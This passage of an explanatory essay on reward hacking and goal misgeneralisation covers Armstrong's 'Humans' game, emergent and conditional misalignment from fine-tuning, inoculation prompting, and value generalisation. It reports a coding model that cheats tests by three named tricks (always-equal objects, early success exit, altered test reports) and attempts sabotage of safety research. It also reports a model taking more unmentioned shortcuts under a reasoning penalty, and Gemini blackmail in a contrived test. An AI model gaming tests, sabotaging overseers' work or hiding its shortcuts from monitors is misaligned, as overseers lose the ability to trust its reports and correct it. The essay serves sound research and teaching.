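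Taking the lower reward avoids having to choose a weight. If the agent does this in each situation, an explosion earns nothing, because $R_c$ gives it no reward. If it instead takes the lower total over a whole episode, it may score better by mixing explosions with drilling. With the same invented figures, and assuming scores add up, an agent that spent four ninths of its time exploding humans and the rest drilling would score about 0.56 under both rewards. For drilling alone, the lower of the two scores is 0.2. Armstrong's agent did not mix the two, perhaps because each explosion can kill several people and leave fewer to save. In a game where the two activities interfered less with each other, applying the rule in each situation would be safer.

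### The behaviour changed, but the concept did not

The agent's good behaviour under $R_c$ suggests that the new model had learned to recognise a rescue. A commenter on Armstrong's experiment copied the code and tested this on altered frames in which either the bar grew but nobody was saved, or a human was saved but the bar stayed frozen.

The model's response to the bar alone was 0.578 before the correction and 0.597 after it. Its response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near 0. The reader found the same pattern with different numbers of negative examples, from none to the 720 that Armstrong had used. The corrected model had learned not to reward explosions and frowning faces, but it still relied on the score bar.

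The reader thinks both models probably treat the bar as necessary and sufficient for a reward. The figures are better evidence that it is necessary than that it is sufficient. There was almost no response without the bar, but the response to the bar alone was not especially strong, so the models may also use some other part of the scene when the bar grows.

The negative examples could not have fixed this, because of where they came from. The agent collected them by playing, and the game's own program makes the bar grow whenever someone is saved and at no other time. Of the four possible combinations, play can therefore supply only two:

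| Was a human saved? | Did the bar grow? | Can it occur in play? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | High reward |
| No | No | Yes, including explosions | Low reward |
| Yes | No | No | High reward |
| No | Yes | No | Low reward |

The frowning face belongs in the second row. It puts a lot of yellow where the bar is, but the bar has not grown. Labelling it as low reward teaches the model to tell a growing bar from a yellow face, but not whether the bar or the rescue counts. More play would not help, because the bar displays the true score and so matches the label in every frame the game can produce.

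The reader then redrew frames of real rescues with the bar frozen and labelled them as high reward. With as few as 40 of these examples, the response to a rescue with a frozen bar rose above 0. In this comparison, the response to the bar alone fell from 0.516 to 0.191. The reader measured both changes on levels the model had not trained on.

The fall is more surprising than the rise, because none of the examples showed the bar growing alone with a label of low reward. A rule that rewards either a rescue or a growing bar would still fit all the examples. The model probably had to learn what a rescue looks like to fit the altered frames, and then relied much less on the bar. Similarly, Brown and Young's agents learned less about a new feature because they already valued another one. The remaining 0.191 is unsurprising, since the data still did not rule out rewarding the bar's growth. Adding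 frames where the bar grows alone, labelled as low reward, would rule that out.

Redrawing the frames required the reader to know that the bar was the proxy, whereas Armstrong's method was meant to work without anyone identifying the important features. A teacher who knows about the bar can more simply cover it up before training starts. The automatic method is for teachers who don't know, and in this game it removed one harmful consequence of the proxy but left the proxy in place.

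The follow-up is one reader's work on one small game. It reports how the reward models responded to altered frames, but not how an agent would play after training on the improved model. Still, its central argument about what play can and cannot supply does not depend on the exact figures.

### How much does the leftover mistake matter?

Rewarding the agent for moving the bar works as long as the agent can move it only by saving people. The mistake becomes dangerous if the agent gains another way to move the bar. Suppose a later version of the game had a third command that lengthened the bar directly. The corrected model would probably reward using it, and the agent would have no reason to keep drilling.

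Armstrong's method could then run again. The agent's high-scoring scenes would show the bar growing with nobody leaving the screen. If the classifier detected the difference, the agent would add those scenes as low-reward examples, and this time the examples would separate the bar from the rescue. So repeated correction can improve the model's concept of a rescue, but only after the agent has found a way to exploit the flaw.

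How many rounds this would take depends on how many flaws there are and how good the agent is at finding them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that almost no reward function for a nontrivial task is perfectly specified, and that more powerful optimisation keeps exposing new flaws. "Humans" had two commands and one conspicuous flaw, so one successful round there gives little reason to expect that a capable agent in a complicated world would run out of flaws to exploit.

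Another approach is to screen experience before the agent learns from it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an agent that predicts how its training would go with and without each new experience. It scores both outcomes by its existing estimate of what is valuable, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to the lower score. In four grid worlds and three simulated movement tasks, ordinary agents found false sources of reward and their true performance collapsed. Agents that screened their experience performed about as well as agents that received the true reward.

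This kind of screening avoids having to learn a bad policy first, but it relies on the existing estimate being sound. In "Humans", the reward model gave the frowning face a high score, so a filter based on that model would probably have let the explosions through. Armstrong's method is better in this respect because it goes back to the labelled examples, which were correct, instead of relying on what the agent learned from them.

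### When the surprising strategy is a good one

Armstrong's method compares the moments when the agent scores, not everything it does to get there. This gives a good new strategy some protection from being mistaken for a wrong goal. Suppose the agent found that blowing up one human early in a level opened a path for ten others. The ten would still walk off to the right as the bar grew, so the high-scoring scenes would look much like those in the examples, apart from some missing obstacles. But the comparison would not prompt anyone to ask whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person for ten.

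This protection does not extend to new kinds of success. Suppose some levels had an exit at the top of the screen, and the designers would have been happy to count anyone who escaped through it as saved. If $R_p$ happened to reward those escapes, the classifier would mark them as unlike the examples. The agent would then label them as low reward, and $R_c$ would learn to ignore or avoid the exit. An agent that followed the lower of the two rewards would let people die even when the exit was within reach. The second comparison would not reveal the problem, since the agent would still be saving people in the familiar way.

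An agent that wrongly distrusts a good idea usually does about as well as the person who taught it, so in most tasks this mistake is less serious than the one the method is meant to prevent. But the agent gives up the chance to do better than its teacher, which is often why someone wanted a trained agent. It cannot find out whether the idea is good by studying the pictures more closely. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) says that extending values to new situations involves moral choices that "don't come free from mere observations". Whether the top exit counts as a rescue is an easy choice of this kind, which a person could settle with one answer.

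### What a toy game can establish

Armstrong presents the experiment as an illustration in a toy model, but it does show that an agent with no understanding of humans or explosions can detect that its successes look wrong and recover good behaviour without new labels. It also shows that how an agent combines two conflicting rewards can matter as much as having the right one available.

We cannot infer from this result how often such a correction would succeed elsewhere. The false reward was easy to see, the agent had only two commands, and the alternative to exploding was nearly as simple as pressing a different key. Armstrong warns that systems can do well on many benchmarks without the ability those benchmarks are supposed to measure. The reader's follow-up suggests that this warning also applies to "Humans", since someone who judged the corrected agent only by the number of people it saved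 would have concluded that it had learned what a rescue was.

To collect the suspicious scenes, the agent first had to learn the bad policy and carry it out. This harms no one in a video game, and a robot could do the same in a good simulator. But the simulator has to contain whatever triggers the false reward. If it left out the frowning face, the agent might behave well throughout the simulation and discover the face only after deployment, when collecting the same evidence would mean blowing up real people.

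## Teaching language models by example

The agent in "Humans" started with no concept of a human or a rescue, so it had to build its goal out of coloured pixels. A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of human text before a teacher shows it any examples, so it already has concepts of rescue, cheating, kindness and malice. Further training mostly strengthens or weakens the concepts it has. This makes many goals much easier to teach, but the examples can strengthen a concept the teacher did not have in mind. A concept like malice applies to almost everything, so strengthening it with examples of one narrow task can change the model's behaviour in many others.

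### Knowing the concept is not enough

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used restaurant reviews to set up a problem similar to the yellow-ball one. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to score the sentiment of each review from 0 to 4. In the training set, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reviews had the opposite pattern, and the model did worse on them than a model trained on reviews without the pattern.

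Llama could tell a complaint from a compliment before this training began, and the intended rule, scoring by sentiment, fitted every example, whereas the mention of ambiance only narrowed the score to two or three values. The model still came to rely partly on ambiance, perhaps because each prompt listed the review's topics, which made that clue very easy to find. Gopher had made a similar mistake, asking needless questions even though its prompt stated the rule in words.

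### Insecure code

In the best-known case, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained finished models further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and gave no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

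In the original study, the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance (reported in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The lower figure is probably the better guide to how far the change spread, because nobody chose those 48 questions for their results.

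In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models on nearly the same flawed code, but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code alone cannot explain it. The two datasets differed in the kind of assistant that would write the code, and the models were evidently sensitive to that difference.

The examples do not have to be harmful. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers also produced some broad misalignment, while training on a matching set of popular tastes did not.

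In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then behaved on other topics as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They trained another model on 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identifies Hitler, but the model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned.

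The old bird names in the examples fit a speaker from the nineteenth century and a modern speaker with an old field guide equally well. But the model already had the concept of "a person from the nineteenth century", which has thousands of implications.

### Examples as evidence about the speaker

One explanation, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose there are only two candidates, a malicious assistant $M$ and a helpful one $H$. After $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the odds between them are

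$$\frac{P(M \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(H \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid M)}{P(x_i \mid H)}.$$

Suppose the odds of malice start at one in a million, and a malicious assistant is twice as likely as a helpful one to produce each piece of flawed code. After 20 examples the odds are about even, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. If the user wants the code for a security course, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the two are almost equally likely to produce it. If the malicious assistant is 1.001 times as likely to produce each example, all 6,000 examples would raise the odds to only about one in 2,500.

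Real training is much less decisive than the formula implies. A ratio of 2 on each of 6,000 examples would leave no doubt that the assistant was malicious, but the real model gave misaligned answers only some of the time. The formula explains little beyond the direction of the effect and why the security course mattered.

The rival explanation, the accumulation account, is that training on bad code changes many parts of the network, some of which also affect other behaviour. The broad change in behaviour would then be a by-product, with nothing like a character involved.

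Nadaf tried to decide between the two by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion parameters, before any harmful training. The model wrote a response, then processed it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical both times, any difference in the network's internal activity came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the differences for the four subjects overlapped by 0.513, compared with about 0.0008 for random directions. Adding this pattern of differences to the activity of the model, still without harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

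So the model already had something like a reckless character before anyone trained it to be reckless. Other work suggests that fine-tuning draws on what a model already has. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned separately on harmful examples and ranked their attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much they contributed to the misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same locations in every model.

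The inference account could also explain why it is hard to fix a training set by deleting its bad examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that sometimes confused dates, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Much of this behavior came from the older "teacher" model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both traits, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. The remaining answers may still have carried traces of the teacher. But Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data were responsible, and they list seven possible explanations.

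### How solid is the effect?

The security-course control is the best evidence for the inference account, but its result did not replicate in Nadaf's smaller model. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced between 1.8% and 5.2% misaligned answers, and fine-tuning on the educational version produced between 4.5% and 8.0%. Only a more sensitive measurement supported the inference account. Nadaf calculated how the first training step on each dataset would change the probability of misaligned answers, and the insecure code raised it more than the educational version did for 69% of the groups of test questions. But the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared, and a first step on ordinary, harmless chat raised the probability more than the insecure code did. A model may need to be larger to infer much from why the user wanted the code.

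Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little further training on good examples quickly reverses the effect. When Rao and colleagues controlled for response length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared.

A single misalignment rate can also be misleading. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, with matched harmless datasets for comparison. Models with the same overall rate could be misaligned in quite different ways. This is hard to explain if misaligned models are all imitating the same malicious character. A model has presumably read about many kinds of bad adviser, and different training examples may strengthen its tendency to imitate different kinds.

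Several independent groups have produced the effect, so it is real, but its size depends on the model, the data and the questions. It is still not easy to predict what a particular set of examples will teach.

### Cheating that spread

Researchers wrote the bad examples in the experiments described so far, but a model trained by reinforcement learning can produce its own. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks that the company had used to train its products. They chose tasks whose automatic tests a program could pass without solving the task, and told the model about ways to do this, either in its prompt or through invented documents.

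*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available code, used the same three tricks. The first returns an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The second ends the program with a signal for success before the tests run. The third alters the test report so that failures appear as passes.

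The Anthropic model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and behave well only for appearances. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The coding tasks had not rewarded any of these other behaviors. According to its title, the replication found only "some" of the same effect outside a company's own training system.

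The reward only marked the tricks as successful, but everything the model has read treats cheating on tests as dishonest, so it could take the tricks as the actions of a dishonest assistant. The CoinRun agent that learned to move right could not have become dishonest, because it had no concept of dishonesty to strengthen. A model that has read about coding assistants that cheat on tests but are otherwise harmless might take on that character instead, which is one reason to expect results to vary between models.

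MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers in conversation. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversations but stayed misaligned when it worked on tasks as an agent, which the safety training had not covered. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept valuing features from an earlier stage of training.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

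Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out how a model solved a task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

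During training, the model came to use words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty very probably caused the drop in mentions.

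It is tempting to say that Google taught "do not take shortcuts" and the model learned "do not mention them". This is partly right. Suppose that the 26% rise in signs reflects the true number of shortcuts. For every 100 at the start, there were then 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
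| Total | 100 | 126 |

Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, but the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of all its shortcuts. On these figures, the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth, so most of the 61% drop in vocabulary must have come from the model saying less about each shortcut or using the words less elsewhere.

The case is also not goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, because the feedback was wrong. If a penalty depends partly on the reasoning, the model is more likely to be penalised for a shortcut it describes than for the same shortcut left undescribed. The undescribed shortcuts were examples that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, and the feedback on them favoured the proxy, so the model learned roughly the behaviour that the penalty encouraged.

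The figures also don't show that the model meant to hide anything. Training makes any behavior that avoids a penalty more common, so the model can learn to write fewer incriminating words without planning to deceive. Either way, someone who relies on the reasoning to catch shortcuts faces much the same problem.

The episode does show that a model's understanding of what people want helps little. A model that calls its own solution a hack has the concept and can apply it correctly. But the training still rewarded some hacks, and the penalty gave the model an incentive not to name them.

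Comparing two training runs gives only rough evidence of which pressure caused a change. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring such pressures directly, by identifying which parts of training make a given trait more common. If it works on large systems, developers might be able to notice a misdirected penalty during training instead of afterwards.

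### Accounting for the behaviour in the prompt

If a request for flawed code stops the model from concluding that the assistant is malicious, as in the security course, a teacher can add such a request to training data she knows to be flawed. In *inoculation prompting*, she adds an instruction to each training prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the same answers as before, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Two teams developed the idea at the same time, and Wichers and colleagues took the name from Daniel Tan.

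Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, a model from OpenAI, on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in other conversations. But when each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. When the training prompts had an instruction about capitals instead, it still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

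Separating yellow from ball in the yellow-ball rooms required a new kind of object, but here a sentence separated the two features without changing any answer in the training data. This is the best evidence that a language model's understanding makes it easier to teach, because the sentence is useless to a learner that doesn't know what Spanish is.

The instruction brings the ratio in the formula close to 1. An assistant told to speak Spanish will do so whatever its usual habits, so its Spanish is no evidence of what those habits are. Tan and colleagues explain that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

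Their further tests support this. With the insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the broad misalignment, but a similar instruction that didn't mention them did not. They also taught a model an invented association, in which a character called Alice always writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it.

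The results on more practical problems are good. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from training on insecure code, examples of cheating and unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model entirely on programs that cheated by returning the one value the visible test expected. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after this training than before. For the restaurant reviews, the best instruction, an explanation that reviews about ambiance score higher, recovered most of the lost accuracy, while an instruction about shoe size did much worse.

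MacDiarmid and colleagues used the method in reinforcement learning. When they told the model in the prompt that cheating on the tests was acceptable, it cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The model still cheats on those tasks, but that is a much smaller problem than sabotage.

The method is limited, as Wichers and colleagues acknowledge, because the teacher has to know about the unwanted behaviour to describe it. If she has never noticed that all the good reviews mention ambiance, she won't write an instruction about it. This is the problem of the attribute nobody listed. A general instruction about malice reduces the problem, since the same instruction worked for three quite different datasets.

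Choosing the words is also partly trial and error. In a test on models that agreed too readily with the user's maths, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that draws out the most unwanted behaviour from the model before training. In four tests, this measure predicted an instruction's success fairly well, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such instructions often failed to draw out harmful advice at all, possibly because the models refused to give it. Asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better. Longer training may also wear away the protection. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

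### Misalignment that returns on cue

A more serious difficulty is that a model can pass the usual tests after a repair and still be misaligned when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment* and found it after each of three common repairs.

The first is to mix the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues combined the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture, and asked the models the eight questions from the original study. They then asked the questions again, telling the models to write their answers inside Python code.

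| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned, usual questions | Misaligned, answer in Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Anyone who gave these models only the usual questions would have concluded that a mixture with 90% insecure code was nearly harmless.

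In another experiment, the researchers used recipes that were poisonous if and only if they contained fish or other seafood. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. After the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

If the examples are malicious recipes for fish and good recipes without fish, neither "be malicious" nor "be helpful" fits them well, but "be malicious when there is fish" fits every one. Adding more good recipes without fish cannot rule out that goal, so the teacher needs examples that can, such as safe recipes for fish.

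The second repair was further training on good examples after the bad ones. It failed, apparently for the same reason. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models then did well on the usual questions but not on those with the Python instruction.

Inoculation prompting, the third repair, can itself create a cue for misalignment. The instruction from training brought the misalignment back, and so did harmless instructions of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course data, which had seemed safe in the original study, was also misaligned when a prompt mentioned educational purposes. So besides understanding the instruction, the model learns that prompts of a certain kind go with bad behaviour, and it recognises them partly by their form.

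Newer versions of the method have the same problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) teaches the model an invented word for a quarantined setting and uses that word in the instructions. Each of the three cues it tested raised misalignment. The model often still behaved badly when the instruction was negated or when English synonyms replaced the invented word, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs.

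*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a remedy that amounts to supplying the missing examples. It starts from an inoculated model, puts the old instruction back, and trains the model to answer as it does when the instruction is absent. These examples contradict the rule "misbehave when this instruction is present". But a teacher can supply such examples only for cues she thinks of, and paraphrases of the instruction may also work as cues.

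Dubiński and colleagues found that all three repairs still helped, often removing misalignment where there was no cue and making it less frequent where there was one. Less misalignment remained after inoculation when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Training at AI companies probably has both properties, so the problem may be milder there than in most of these experiments.

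### Removing a concept during training

Instead of explaining the bad examples away, a developer can try to stop the model from using the concept they would strengthen. Nadaf did this with the pattern that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Let $h$ be the list of numbers that represents the network's activity at some point, and let the columns of $P$ be the perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that make up the pattern. At every step of fine-tuning, the method replaces $h$ with

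$$h' = h - P P^{T} h,$$

which removes the part of the activity that lies along those directions and leaves the rest alone. The model still trains on the same bad examples, but it cannot represent them as the work of a reckless speaker in the usual way.

Removing the selected directions cut the fine-tuned model's rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The answers also became more coherent, so the model had not simply broken down. Removing the same number of random directions did not change the rate of misaligned answers.

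A developer can make this repair without describing the bad examples, but has to know which concept to remove and where the network represents it. Nadaf found the directions to remove by using prompts about reckless and cautious speakers, which assumes that recklessness is the danger. Removing the same directions would probably do little for a model that had started to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

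The larger drawback is that the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training examples. If a teacher's data mix a skill she wants with signs of a character she doesn't, this method may remove both. Tan and colleagues' inoculated models, by contrast, kept the narrow behaviour. Nadaf tested only one model, so a more precise choice of directions might work better in others.

Waiting until after training to remove the pattern worked less well. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the finished model's parameters, and none of them eliminated the tendency to misalignment. In the clearest case, about 97% of the pattern re-formed in the part of the network that the edit had cleared.

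## What this means for how goals are specified

Most of the repairs described so far depend on the teacher knowing what is wrong with her examples. Stuart Armstrong doubts that people can close such gaps one at a time. In 2026, Armstrong argued that AI systems need a general ability to extend human values to situations that nobody has described or demonstrated, which he calls value generalisation. His argument goes like this:

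1. Human values are not defined for every future situation.
2. An agent that optimises a goal will seek out the situations where the goal's definition and the intention behind it come apart.
3. Most known alignment failures are failures to extend a goal beyond the situations that defined it.
4. An explicit ability to extend values is therefore necessary for alignment, and nearly sufficient.

The claims about undefined values and optimising agents are largely right. The claim that most failures are of one kind depends partly on how the terms are defined, and the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports.

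### Undefined values, and agents that find the gaps

Armstrong's talk *"Generalised" models* gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This person's strong preferences fit together well enough while Yugoslavia exists. Once it breaks up, loyalty to Croatia, to communism and to Yugoslavia can require quite different things, and the person's earlier opinions may not settle which comes first. Future technology could make the instruction "prevent human suffering" unclear in the same way. Its meaning is clear in ordinary cases, but not for an imperfect computer copy of a person, or for a mind that is part human and part language model.

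One reply is that unclear boundaries do little harm. Nobody can say exactly when a sprouting acorn becomes a tree, but people still plant oak woods. An agent could likewise keep to the clear cases.

Optimisation can push an agent towards cases that its goal leaves unclear. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans. Under its written goal, 999 ordinary plans score up to 10, and one that exploits a gap in the wording scores 50. An agent that picked a plan at random would choose the exploit about once in 1,000 tries, but an agent that picks the highest score chooses it every time. The exploding agent in "Humans" made a similar choice when a frowning face scored more than a rescue.

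This only happens if the agent gains by exploiting the gap. The yellow-ball robot took the cube because the cube was nearer, and with the same wrong goal it would have taken the ball if the ball had been nearer. Designers can also limit how hard an agent optimises, for instance by making it choose among plans that a person might have made. The tendency Armstrong identified therefore grows with an agent's abilities and with the pressure on it to score well. It is a good reason to worry about capable agents, but not every agent will look for gaps.

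### Is it all one failure?

Armstrong groups many known problems under one heading, including the Goodhart effect, wireheading and adversarial examples. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to break the link between a feature and the concept it stands for.

If these really are one failure, that affects how developers can protect against it. AI safety researchers increasingly favour defence in depth, which means using several techniques in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether different alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. If three techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If they all fail in the same unfamiliar situations, they fail together once in ten. Armstrong's view implies a rate closer to one in ten.

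But failures that fit the same description may have different causes. Every goal comes from situations that a person imagined or demonstrated, so almost any mistake can count as a failure to extend the goal beyond those situations. The agent that flipped over a Lego block did so during training, on the task for which its designers wrote the reward, yet Armstrong could still say that they had pictured stacking and that their reward did not extend to flipping. The remedies also differ. When a penalty reached a model's reasoning, Google could fix the problem by removing the penalty, without any AI learning to extend a concept.

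*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disagrees more directly, denying that the main obstacle is AIs ending up "confused or mistaken about what the supervisors want them to want". Armstrong agrees that an agent could understand what its teacher wants and still pursue something else, so the dispute is partly over whether "value generalisation" should also cover getting the agent to care about it.

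He concedes that grouping the problems together is "a judgement call", and that his whole case depends on it. He proposes testing the grouping by attempting the project and seeing whether it succeeds quickly or splits into unconnected problems. That is a fair test, although slow progress would be hard to interpret.

### Necessary, and nearly sufficient?

The argument that this problem must be solved is that nobody can divide alignment into simpler parts that avoid it. Armstrong worked for years on such parts, including an AI that is indifferent to being switched off. This AI would not stop anyone from pressing its off-button, but it would have no reason to protect the button either, and might melt it down to make a commemorative coin. To avoid this, the AI has to work out what the button's purpose implies in cases its designers never listed.

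Relying on human feedback has a similar difficulty, because the feedback should come from someone who is well informed and not coerced. An AI that warned a parent to act at once or lose a child would be applying enormous pressure, but most people would want the warning if the danger were real and there was no time to explain. Whether the warning counts as coercion depends on many other values, and on whether the AI let the danger develop.

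These examples show that some generalisation is necessary, but not how much. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motivations only have to produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. On this view, an assistant that refuses to seize control of a bank doesn't need an opinion on the rights of imperfect computer copies. The essay acknowledges that important problems remain. The refusal still has to carry over from training to the first occasion when it matters, and an agent with long-term aims may find a harmful route that its scruples don't quite cover.

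Refusing to act probably takes much less generalisation than acting wisely. Armstrong's plan has three parts: recognising that a situation is new in a way that affects values, working out which features matter there, and reaching a decision that the AI can then criticise and improve. An AI that managed only the first part could stop and ask for help, which would already make it safer.

Being able to extend values is only "nearly sufficient" because other conditions must also be met. The AI has to adopt the extended values as its own goals, which is why Armstrong wants an explicit procedure whose output becomes the goal. ACE did this on a small scale. Someone also has to choose good values to start from, and Armstrong acknowledges that faithfully extending a malicious person's values would do harm.

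### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

An AI might avoid the need for definitions by watching what people do and inferring what they value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a person's values would remain ambiguous even if the AI knew exactly what that person would do in every possible situation. In the yellow-ball rooms, by contrast, a new kind of object could settle which goal the teacher meant.

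It arises because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants by a reward function $R$ and the pursuit by a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy:

$$\pi = p(R).$$

The AI can observe $\pi$, but it has to infer both $p$ and $R$. Suppose the yellow-ball teacher fetches the ball herself when she is rested, but grabs a nearby cube when she is tired. Most people would say that she wants the ball and makes mistakes when tired. Other explanations fit equally well:

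| Her planner | Her reward | What an AI serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well when rested and badly when tired | Gains points for yellow balls | Bring her the ball, especially when she is tired |
| Always takes the best action | Gains points for doing whatever she in fact does | Help her take the cube when she is tired |
| Always takes the worst action | Loses points for doing whatever she in fact does | Prevent her usual behaviour |
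| Follows fixed habits regardless of reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Acts as the planner in the top row would if her reward were reversed | Loses points for yellow balls | Keep yellow balls away from her |

A planner that follows fixed habits is compatible with every possible reward function, so behaviour alone rules none of them out. The AI cannot protect itself by choosing its own policy carefully, either. For any policy $\pi$ it might follow, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret possible:

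$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit can be combined to give the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the three pairs in the middle of the table are easy to build from the policy. For instance, "gain a point for doing whatever $\pi$ does" is only a few symbols longer than $\pi$. So for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits,

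$$K(\text{odd pair}) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The pair in the bottom row is about as simple as the natural one, because it only puts a minus sign in front of the planner and the reward.

They also argue, more tentatively, that the natural explanation is much more complex than the odd ones because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and the same person may change her mind, so the policy may not contain information about what counts as a mistake.

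Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, an odd pair takes 10,020, and the natural pair takes 10,500. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, the odd pair starts out $2^{480}$ times as likely as the natural one.

### Replies to the Occam result

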